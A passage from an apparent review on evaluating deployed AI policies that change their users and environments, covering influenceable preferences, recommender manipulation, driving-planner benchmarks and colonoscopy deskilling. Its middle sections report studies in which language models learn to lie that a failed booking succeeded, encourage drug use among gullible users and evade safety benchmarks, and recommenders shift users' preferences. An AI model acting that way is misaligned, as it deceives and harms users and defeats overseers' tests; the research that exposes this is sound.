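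Some deployments give people little to respond to. In the model of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, $\alpha$ may be zero if the predictions are only descriptive, or if whoever makes them has no economic power over the people concerned. One example could be a program that scores old X-rays for a research archive, with output no clinician sees. The two-environment argument still holds mathematically, but its harmful environment would be far-fetched, and an analyst could reasonably dismiss it using knowledge from outside the logs.

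A response must also be able to break the standard. If the new policy gave wrong advice in 0.4% of cases instead of 2%, the hospital would stay under its 0.5% limit even if clinicians stopped checking altogether, as long as wrong advice did not become more common after deployment.

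## What alignment means when the policy changes people's preferences

Suppose the hospital's analysts knew $M(\pi)$ exactly, including how every clinician and patient would respond to the new policy. They could then calculate the policy's return with no response error. But the rewards in that return are supposed to represent what people want. If the policy changes what people want, the analysts have an old reward function and a new one, and they cannot determine from $M(\pi)$ which to use.

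*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

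### Rewards that the policy can move

The model that Carroll and colleagues propose, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable $\theta$ to the usual states and actions. It stands for a person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities become

$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t) ,$$

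so an action can change the person as well as the world. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and any step can be scored by any of them, including those of cognitive states the person is not in at the time. Bob can have a view today about being happily manipulated next year. If no single policy is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

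With $\theta$ in the state, somebody still has to decide whether to score each step by current, earlier or later preferences. Adding the clinicians' catch rate to the state, by contrast, turned a changing environment into an ordinary coverage problem.

Bob, in their example, dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system either shows him some or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state he gives 10 to doing nothing and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist he gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to being shown more. Over three steps, starting from his natural state, two policies get these totals:

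| Preferences used for scoring | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 30 | −300 |
| At each moment | 30 | 100 |
| At the end | 30 | 300 |

The first policy is better by Bob's original preferences, and the second is better by either of the other two standards. This example involves no uncertainty about Bob or the system.

### Earlier, current and later preferences

If developers score a policy by the preferences people held before deployment, the policy cannot raise its score by changing those preferences. This protects Bob as long as he starts in his natural state. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he drifted back to his natural state by chance, that policy would make him a conspiracy theorist again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll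 and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learned its reward from a user who endorsed his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

A policy judged by preferences fixed in advance can still change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet he hates it, and scores every further step at −10. A variant judges the policy by the preferences he would have developed without the assistant, which allows for the ordinary changes of growing up. But he would have kept his ambition anyway, so the assistant still pushes him.

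Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that moment is appealing because that person is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this standard when they maximise total engagement, since users click according to what they want at the time. The standard can favour making people easier to please if the later gains outweigh the initial loss. In Bob's case, they don't over two steps, where never showing totals 20 and always showing totals 0, but they do over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two reward functions, predictable transitions and an irreversible change of preferences. If the average reward attainable after the change exceeds the best attainable without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the period is long enough.

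Scoring each step by the person's preferences at that moment can even favour influence that the person opposes both before and after. Suppose someone initially rates being left alone 5 and being influenced 0, and influence raises these ratings to 25 and 20. In both states the person would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15, whereas influencing them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The calculation assumes that a 20 from the later self means more satisfaction than a 5 from the earlier one, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

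A shorter planning period removes some of a policy's influence on users' preferences, but not all of it. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and disillusions users later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

The case for using people's final preferences is that judgement often improves with experience. A student may value a hard course only after finishing it. But this standard gives the policy the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores the person's earlier objections. Even with a single step, it favours converting Bob, because he scores the conversion at 100 afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think this standard resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which raters compare finished responses that may already have swayed them, perhaps through flattery or an authoritative tone. They acknowledge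 that this is a change of preferences only in a loose sense.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI systems, gives a reason to distrust people's satisfaction after a policy has changed their preferences. Someone who has gradually handed over their judgement to a system may be entirely happy with that, so their consent is not evidence that they are still choosing freely.

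### Changes the person would endorse

A stricter standard permits only changes that the person would endorse. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated the preferences people use to judge it. He proposed that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

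Carroll and colleagues extend Pettigrew's test to policies that act over many steps. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta ,$$

where $V_\theta$ is the expected return scored by $R_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, they look for one that no other passing policy beats for some $\theta$ without doing worse for another. Someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher shows what this permits. If the undecided self, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, a system may encourage either career.

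For Bob, the standard rules out showing him any conspiracy theories at all, since his natural self would score that below doing nothing. That seems right, but the standard also rules out much that people might welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives the nudge −100. Once energised, she gives it 100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so no rule that uses only the numbers can permit the nudge and forbid the conspiracy theories. The two hospitals with identical logs posed a similar problem, but an analyst could tell them apart by watching what happened after deployment, whereas watching Bob and Diana for longer would not settle which self's preferences should count.

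Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that the test is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable, and would have a system maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. This limit alone would not protect Bob. A fully converted Bob thinks the always-show policy could not have been better, so the policy passes with no dissatisfaction. Never showing him anything passes in the same way. Kanwal and Tran add other limits, including one on conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. That limit might rule out a conversion that left Bob torn, but it could still allow a quick and thorough one.

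Another approach is to ask what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI system should follow a change in someone's moral judgements when the new judgements reflect well-formed preferences, such as those reached by deliberating over all the information presented, and might ignore other changes. This protects Bob better than relying on his final satisfaction, but the developers then need evidence of how his mind changed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations with chatbots, includes a related test in its instructions for classifying them. The test is whether a user's moral judgements have changed in ways that do not reflect the user's "authentic values", for example because the user uncritically adopted a confident verdict. Whoever applies that test needs some idea of which values are authentic, and so has already chosen between the old preferences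 and the new.

### Whose preferences a certificate uses

People gave the logged approval scores while $\beta$ was in use, when they held preferences $\theta_\beta$. Even a perfect offline estimate based on those scores gives $V_{\theta_\beta}(\pi; M(\beta))$. Correcting for how the environment responds to $\pi$ would give $V_{\theta_\beta}(\pi; M(\pi))$, which is still the policy's value by the old preferences.

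Suppose a platform certifies that a policy will score at least zero with users over three steps. An auditor who uses Bob's ratings from before deployment gives the always-show policy −300 and fails it. A second auditor, who asks Bob to rate all three steps afterwards, gives it 300 and passes it. Neither has made a mistake, because the certificate did not specify which of Bob's ratings to use. A certificate can also be correct even when the policy leaves the user unhappy. An assistant that pushes the reluctant poet into his career meets the standard set by his logged ambition, but he is miserable.

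The old policy may also have shaped the preferences in the log. If a platform's previous recommender turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his recorded approval favours more conspiracy theories, so the check gives a higher score to a policy that continues the old influence. Real logs also mix data from different people and dates. Carroll and colleagues point out that a reward function learned from such data will usually blend many cognitive states in a way that nobody chose.

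If analysts use later preferences instead, the log lacks the scores they need, because it has none from people as $\pi$ would change them. Analysts could survey others who already hold such preferences, using existing conspiracy theorists to stand in for a converted Bob. Carroll and colleagues outline such a method, which assumes that people in the same cognitive state share a reward function and that everyone's cognitive states change by the same rules. The survey would supply the missing scores, but analysts would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

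A certificate can at least state which preferences it uses to judge the policy. For example, it might state with 95% confidence that users' average score over the six months after deployment will be at least 7 out of 10, judged by the preferences they expressed in the month before. Changing preferences are less of a problem for certificates about harms such as death, which a hospital can count without asking anyone's opinion. But if harm includes side effects that some patients would accept for a longer life, the policy's advice may change how patients weigh those side effects against living longer.

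### Whether any influence is legitimate

Some researchers would avoid these choices by giving the policy no incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues attribute this aim to Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2022), who design training so that a system does not learn that it can gain by changing the reward function. The approach assumes that accidental changes are generally less harmful than changes a system has an incentive to make. Its appeal is that nobody needs to list which influences are good. Some of the public would probably sympathise. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions, though they did not necessarily oppose all influence.

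Critics reply that some systems exist to influence people. A tutor that doesn't change how its students think has failed, as has a therapy chatbot that changes nothing in its users. When Carroll and colleagues required a policy to let preferences follow their natural course, doing nothing was the only optimal policy in most of their examples. Kanwal and Tran add that any design makes some choices easier than others, so no system can be neutral. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in values, but should not prevent legitimate ones either. A policy that preserved everyone's present opinions would prevent legitimate changes.

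A defender of the no-incentive view could accept all this and still object to rewarding influence. Developers could reward a tutor for clear and accurate explanations, and not for how much its students' opinions change. The students would still change, but the tutor would have no incentive to push them. This seems reasonable for a tutor, as long as its explanations aren't rated by the students, whom it could flatter. It works less well for the therapy chatbot, whose users come because they want to change.

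Anyone who thinks some influence is legitimate has to say which kinds are, and recent proposals mostly look at the means. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with manipulation, which often works covertly and bypasses deliberation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) turns a similar distinction into a training rule that the model may influence people only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. In *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a study of personalised robots, influence may be acceptable if it is open, helps people pursue their own goals and lets them knowingly refuse it. Under any of these tests, teaching Bob how to weigh evidence is acceptable, even if it changes his mind about many things.

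Rules about means also suit an offline check better than rules about results. Reviewers can run the candidate on logged situations and look for false claims or emotional pressure in what it writes, without knowing how anyone will respond. But the text alone is sometimes not enough. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. If the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, the nudge may support their interests. If the nudge is mainly meant to satisfy an insurer's rules on behaviour, it may be exploitative. Reviewers who saw only the message could not tell these cases apart, so they would also need to know what the developers had trained the agent to achieve.

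## Experiments in simulated environments

The designer of a simulation writes the rule $M$ that turns a deployed policy into an environment. The designer can therefore run a candidate $\pi$ in both $M(\beta)$ and $M(\pi)$ and subtract one return from the other to get the response error, whereas the hospital's analysts have only observed $M(\beta)$. Researchers have built simulations of systems that change their users, and driving researchers have scored the same planners on recorded traffic and in simulated traffic that reacts to them. The people in all these simulations react according to a rule or model that someone chose.

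### Learners that gain by changing their users

A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its audience into people whose clicks are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes "auto-induced distributional shift". They asked which learning algorithms would exploit such a shift when their developers had not meant them to.

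One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Over many rounds, an agent that always defects averages −0.5 and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then kept the same reward function but added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the agents often cooperated, giving up current reward for a higher reward in the next round.

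The game also shows how an offline check can go wrong. Suppose the logs come from an agent that defected at random 90% of the time, and the analyst doesn't know that the previous move affects the reward. The average logged reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 = −0.9 for cooperating and 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 for defecting. The check therefore rates always defecting 0.5 higher, but after deployment always cooperating earns 0.5 more per move. An analyst who recorded the previous move could correct this error because only one past move affects the reward in this game, but a real user's history is much longer.

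Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news service. Users belong to several types, and the recommender chooses the top article for each visitor. Seeing an article always raises that type's interest in the article's topic, and makes the type more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interests it. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type. Over 20 runs, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and their users changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, they had also changed their users more than equally accurate recommenders without it, a difference that a developer could not see by comparing accuracy alone.

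Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built this environment so that the shift would occur, so the experiment is not evidence about real news readers. But it shows that a seemingly harmless change to the training method can increase a policy's effect on its users. They also tried a remedy, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. In the game, the remedy reduced cooperation to near the ordinary level in most settings, but it did not work well in the news service.

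### Predicting preference shifts from logs

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how well logs could predict a recommender's effect on its users. Their simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as an angle, and engagement is higher when the two angles are close. Users choose items partly at random, favouring the more engaging ones. Over time they adopt preferences that suit the content they expect to see, a rule adapted from an economic model. All the users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Their choices are more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

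A recommender trained by reinforcement learning changed users' preferences. Its total engagement over a user's history averaged 7.49, against 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next step. But when Carroll and colleagues scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences, the first recommender scored −0.08 and the second 1.99. The scores were −1.09 and 2.01 when they used the preferences that users would have developed with a random recommender, which they treat as a rough stand-in for natural change. A third recommender, trained to do well on all three scores, had somewhat lower engagement than the first but did much better on the other two.

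A company would have to predict these effects before deployment. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 logged histories of ten steps each, which a mixture of recommenders had produced. The network predicts how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. Because this is a simulation, they could compare its estimates with the true values:

| Preferences used for scoring | Engagement only: true | Engagement only: estimated | All three scores: true | All three scores: estimated |
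|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| With a random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The estimates rank the two recommenders correctly by total score, even though the network never observed the users' preferences directly. But they are least accurate for the recommender that shifts preferences most, overestimating its performance and giving two of its scores the wrong sign. The gap was wider when Carroll and colleagues trained the engagement-only recommender inside the fitted user model, as a company might do to avoid experimenting on users. Its estimated total was 7.17 and its true total was 3.36, probably because training found policies that the model scored too high. For the recommender trained on all three scores, the corresponding totals were 15.15 and 15.52.

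These results also depend on favourable conditions. The network was given the general rule by which users choose among items, although its predictions remained fairly accurate when that rule was somewhat wrong. The logs covered several recommenders, and a company with only one would have less to learn from. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways.

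### Language models that act on their own effects

A language model can change its own later inputs even when nobody retrains it. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) describe a model that writes Twitter posts to attract engagement. It rereads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They argue that a static test set misses this because its inputs are fixed and don't change in response to the model's outputs. The first post may be harmless, but later posts depend on rounds of feedback that the test set doesn't include.

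Developers can also train a model on its users' reactions, which creates an incentive for it to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use and rewarded it for encouraging them. The model learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

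Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users easy to exploit in this way and gave the model background information about each user. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told that the exploitable users were gullible.

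Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change in behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two published tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, even when every simulated user was exploitable. In the therapy setting with 2% exploitable users, the scores did not differ from those of the original model. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks could have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

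Much of this is a failure of test coverage. The benchmarks did not include the kinds of conversation in which the model had learned to misbehave, and the simulated users' rating habits stayed the same throughout training. With the right test conversations, a developer could have caught some of the behaviour before release. Another language model, used as a judge, recognised the harmful replies in the therapy conversations but often missed subtler ones in the booking setting. An outside auditor would also have trouble choosing the test conversations, because the harmful behaviour appears mainly on inputs like those used in training.

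In a third setting, users ask whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. This setting comes closer to one where the environment responds to the policy. The model learned to omit the risks, more users went ahead, and those who did gave higher ratings afterwards because the simulation gave them a good experience. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, but they argue that the broader result requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. Both families of models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

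### Recorded drives and simulated traffic

Driving provides the most direct comparison, because researchers can score the same planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path, against a recording and in simulated traffic. *NuPlan* (2021) introduced a benchmark with three tests. In the open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at each moment and gets a score for how closely that path matches the human driver's, but the car never follows the proposed path. In the non-reactive test, the planner controls a simulated car while all other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. In the reactive test, the other vehicles respond to the car using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that makes each vehicle accelerate or brake according to its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead.

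Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran seven planners through all three tests on 1,118 scenarios drawn from real driving. They also replayed the human driver's recorded path. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open-loop | Non-reactive | Reactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
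| GC-PGP | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM used as a planner | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Recorded human path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of the seven planners and the worst non-reactive score. This small neural network uses only the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route, ignoring other traffic. IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, comes last in the open-loop test but outperforms every purely learned planner in the non-reactive and reactive tests. Dauner and colleagues also lowered IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 metres per second squared. Its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48 while its reactive score fell from 77 to 54, so a team that relied on the open-loop test would have adopted the slower version.

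The open-loop score can change even when the driving doesn't. PDM-Hybrid adds a neural network to PDM-Closed to correct the part of the proposed path more than two seconds ahead. This correction doubles the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but the simulated car steers by only the first two seconds of the path, so it performs the same manoeuvres.

### Accumulated errors and other drivers' reactions

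Other drivers' reactions are only one possible cause of these reversals. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. An open-loop test uses situations that the human driver reached, whereas a planner that controls the car creates its own. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe path for differing from the human's, and they usually leave out both rule violations and other road users' reactions. Closed-loop scores also depend on details of the car's controller and the simulator.

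The three nuPlan tests partly separate the causes of the reversals. In the non-reactive test, unlike the open-loop test, the planner controls the car and the scoring formula is different, but the other traffic still follows the recording. Dauner and colleagues show one scenario in which IDM takes a different lane from the human driver and stays safely on the road, so it loses points only in the open-loop test. In the same scenario, PDM-Open starts close to the human's path, but its small errors accumulate until it leaves the road. The reactive test uses the same formula as the non-reactive test and changes only the other vehicles' behaviour, which moves the seven planners' scores by at most 4 points, sometimes upwards. The reversals in this study therefore come almost entirely from the scoring and the planners' own accumulated errors.

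Other planners are more sensitive to reacting traffic. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the score of Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitating recorded drives, falls from 90 on replayed traffic to 83 when the traffic reacts. The paper's own planner, which learns from rewards, drops only from 91.3 to 90.6. Two planners with nearly the same score on replayed traffic can therefore differ by almost 8 points when the traffic reacts.

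Newer checks against recorded data predict simulated driving much better than distance from the human path does. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compiled published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM checks a single four-second path against recorded traffic for collisions, lane departures and progress. Bench2Drive runs the planner through 220 short simulated routes. Across eight planners, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both ranked the planners in the same order. For distance from the human path, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners. Distance is an error measure, so a good predictor would have a correlation near −1. With so few planners, −0.36 is indistinguishable from chance, and the values they print give about −0.14.

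Three pairs of planners changed places between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, even with a correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive had the best collision and lane-keeping scores on NAVSIM and ranked third overall, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses few points on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Bench2Drive multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving penalty and for a timeout, so two slow-driving penalties and a timeout reduce the score to about a third.

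That explanation concerns accumulated errors, but Wang and colleagues also describe a gap that arises because other drivers react to the car. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle on NAVSIM, that vehicle carries on as recorded, so the manoeuvre may look safe even though a real driver might brake or swerve. They regard this gap as unavoidable in any open-loop test. Their correlations cannot show how much it contributes, because they did not vary the traffic's behaviour separately. Researchers also disagree about whether Bench2Drive's traffic reacts. Wang and colleagues treat it as reactive, while Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, classify it as non-reactive.

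Comparing versions of a single planner removes differences in design. *iPad* (2025) took 20 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from each of two versions of one planner. Checkpoints that did better on collision measures against replayed traffic tended to do worse on Bench2Drive. The paper suggests that this may be because the replayed vehicles do not react, but it did not test this explanation.

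*WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated highway work zones. Their overall driving scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one covered more of the route by driving aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Replaying a recording cannot reveal this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

### How far results depend on the simulated people

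In the study by Dauner and colleagues, the recorded human path scored 94 points when the traffic did not react and 80 when it did. This loss mostly measures how IDM traffic differs from real traffic, rather than how the environment responds to the car. The human driver is the logging policy here, and the other drivers in the recording had already reacted to that driver. If the same car drives the same path again, realistic traffic should behave much as it did before, so a faithful simulator ought to reproduce $M(\beta)$. A replayed car also cannot adjust to the difference in traffic, which makes the loss larger.

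Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM traffic with vehicles controlled by a model trained on recorded driving. On a random set of nuPlan scenarios, the recorded human path scored 75.86 in IDM traffic and 94.25 in the learned traffic. Part of the increase comes from the test's design, because only the vehicles interacting most with the car use the learned model and the rest repeat their recorded movements. Even so, most of the drop in score that seemed to come from other drivers' reactions disappeared when the model of those drivers changed.

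The choice of traffic model also changed the ranking of planners. These are scores from a set of harder scenarios:

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| IDM used as a planner | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PlanTF, which learns by imitating human driving, ranks last of these five planners in IDM traffic and second in learned traffic. In both tests, the surrounding vehicles react to the planner, and the scenarios and scoring formula are the same. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) had already warned that IDM might have an unfair advantage as a planner when the surrounding vehicles follow a similar rule. PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid also build on IDM, and all three planners score lower in learned traffic. The learned traffic model matches recorded driving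 more closely on several measures, so the ranking in learned traffic is probably the better guide, but this comparison includes no tests on real roads.

None of these traffic models includes slow changes in drivers' habits. A simulated driver brakes when a car cuts in, but doesn't learn over several months that self-driving cars always give way. A planner can therefore pass a reactive driving test even if other drivers would eventually exploit its caution.

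A simulation can show that a failure follows from a particular response to the policy, and researchers can trace how it happens by changing one part at a time. The size of the failure among real people depends on how strongly they respond, which the designer of a simulation has to assume. In a simulated hospital, the designer would choose how far clinicians' catch rate falls, and that choice would determine whether the policy breaks the harm limit. Measuring the actual drop requires studying clinicians who use such tools.

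## Studies of users and operators of deployed systems

Some of the most direct measurements of how a deployed system changes its operators come from colonoscopy. An endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI tools can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, these tools raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Until recently, few researchers had measured how well doctors who use these tools perform without them.

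### Endoscopists before and after routine AI assistance

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection tool at the end of 2021. The centres were part of a trial that switched the tool on or off by date, so their endoscopists used it on some days and not on others. The main comparison is between colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. It excludes the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while staff were getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

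| Period | Tool | Colonoscopies | With an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Most endoscopists got worse and only four improved. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so there is no sign in the study that the doctors missed more of those.

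The table also shows how a randomised trial can mislead. In the second period, the tool seems to raise detection by 2.9 percentage points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But detection with the tool was still 3.1 points below the rate before anyone had it, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, because doctors in the comparison group also used AI in other examinations. Switching the tool on and off by date measures its effect on a single examination, but misses any change that deployment causes in how doctors work when the tool is off.

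A before-and-after comparison includes those days, but also everything else that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that this extra workload, rather than the AI, could explain the result. Hurried endoscopists might find less, and the researchers had no data on how long each one spent inspecting the colon.

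The patients changed too, with their median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share of men rising from 38% to 45%. The adjusted analysis allows for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, fell by 12.1 points. Some of that may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one. The study is a serious warning about deskilling, but it does not establish how much of the fall the tool caused.

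### Detection after the tool is removed

A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without a detection tool, then with one, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

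| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's rise to 39.5% was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range.

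The results may differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the tool is gone. The Polish decline could also have had another cause, or the studies' different outcome measures could explain the gap. If doctors who rely on a tool mainly overlook small growths, a count of polyps of 5 mm or more would miss most of the change.

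The Norwegian study uses each endoscopist as their own control, which removes differences between doctors but not the effect of time. In the inexperienced group, third-phase colonoscopies took place on average nearly two years after the first ones. These doctors may have improved with practice and also lost some skill by using the tool, leaving little net change. Pedersen and colleagues see the same difficulty in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection also did not decline after AI was introduced.

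*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A stronger test would randomly assign whole centres to receive the tool or not, then measure unaided detection in both groups. The comparison centres would have the same seasons and national policies, but their doctors would have had no exposure to the tool.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

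In the invented hospital example, the crucial number is how often clinicians catch wrong advice. Experimenters can measure something close to this by planting errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

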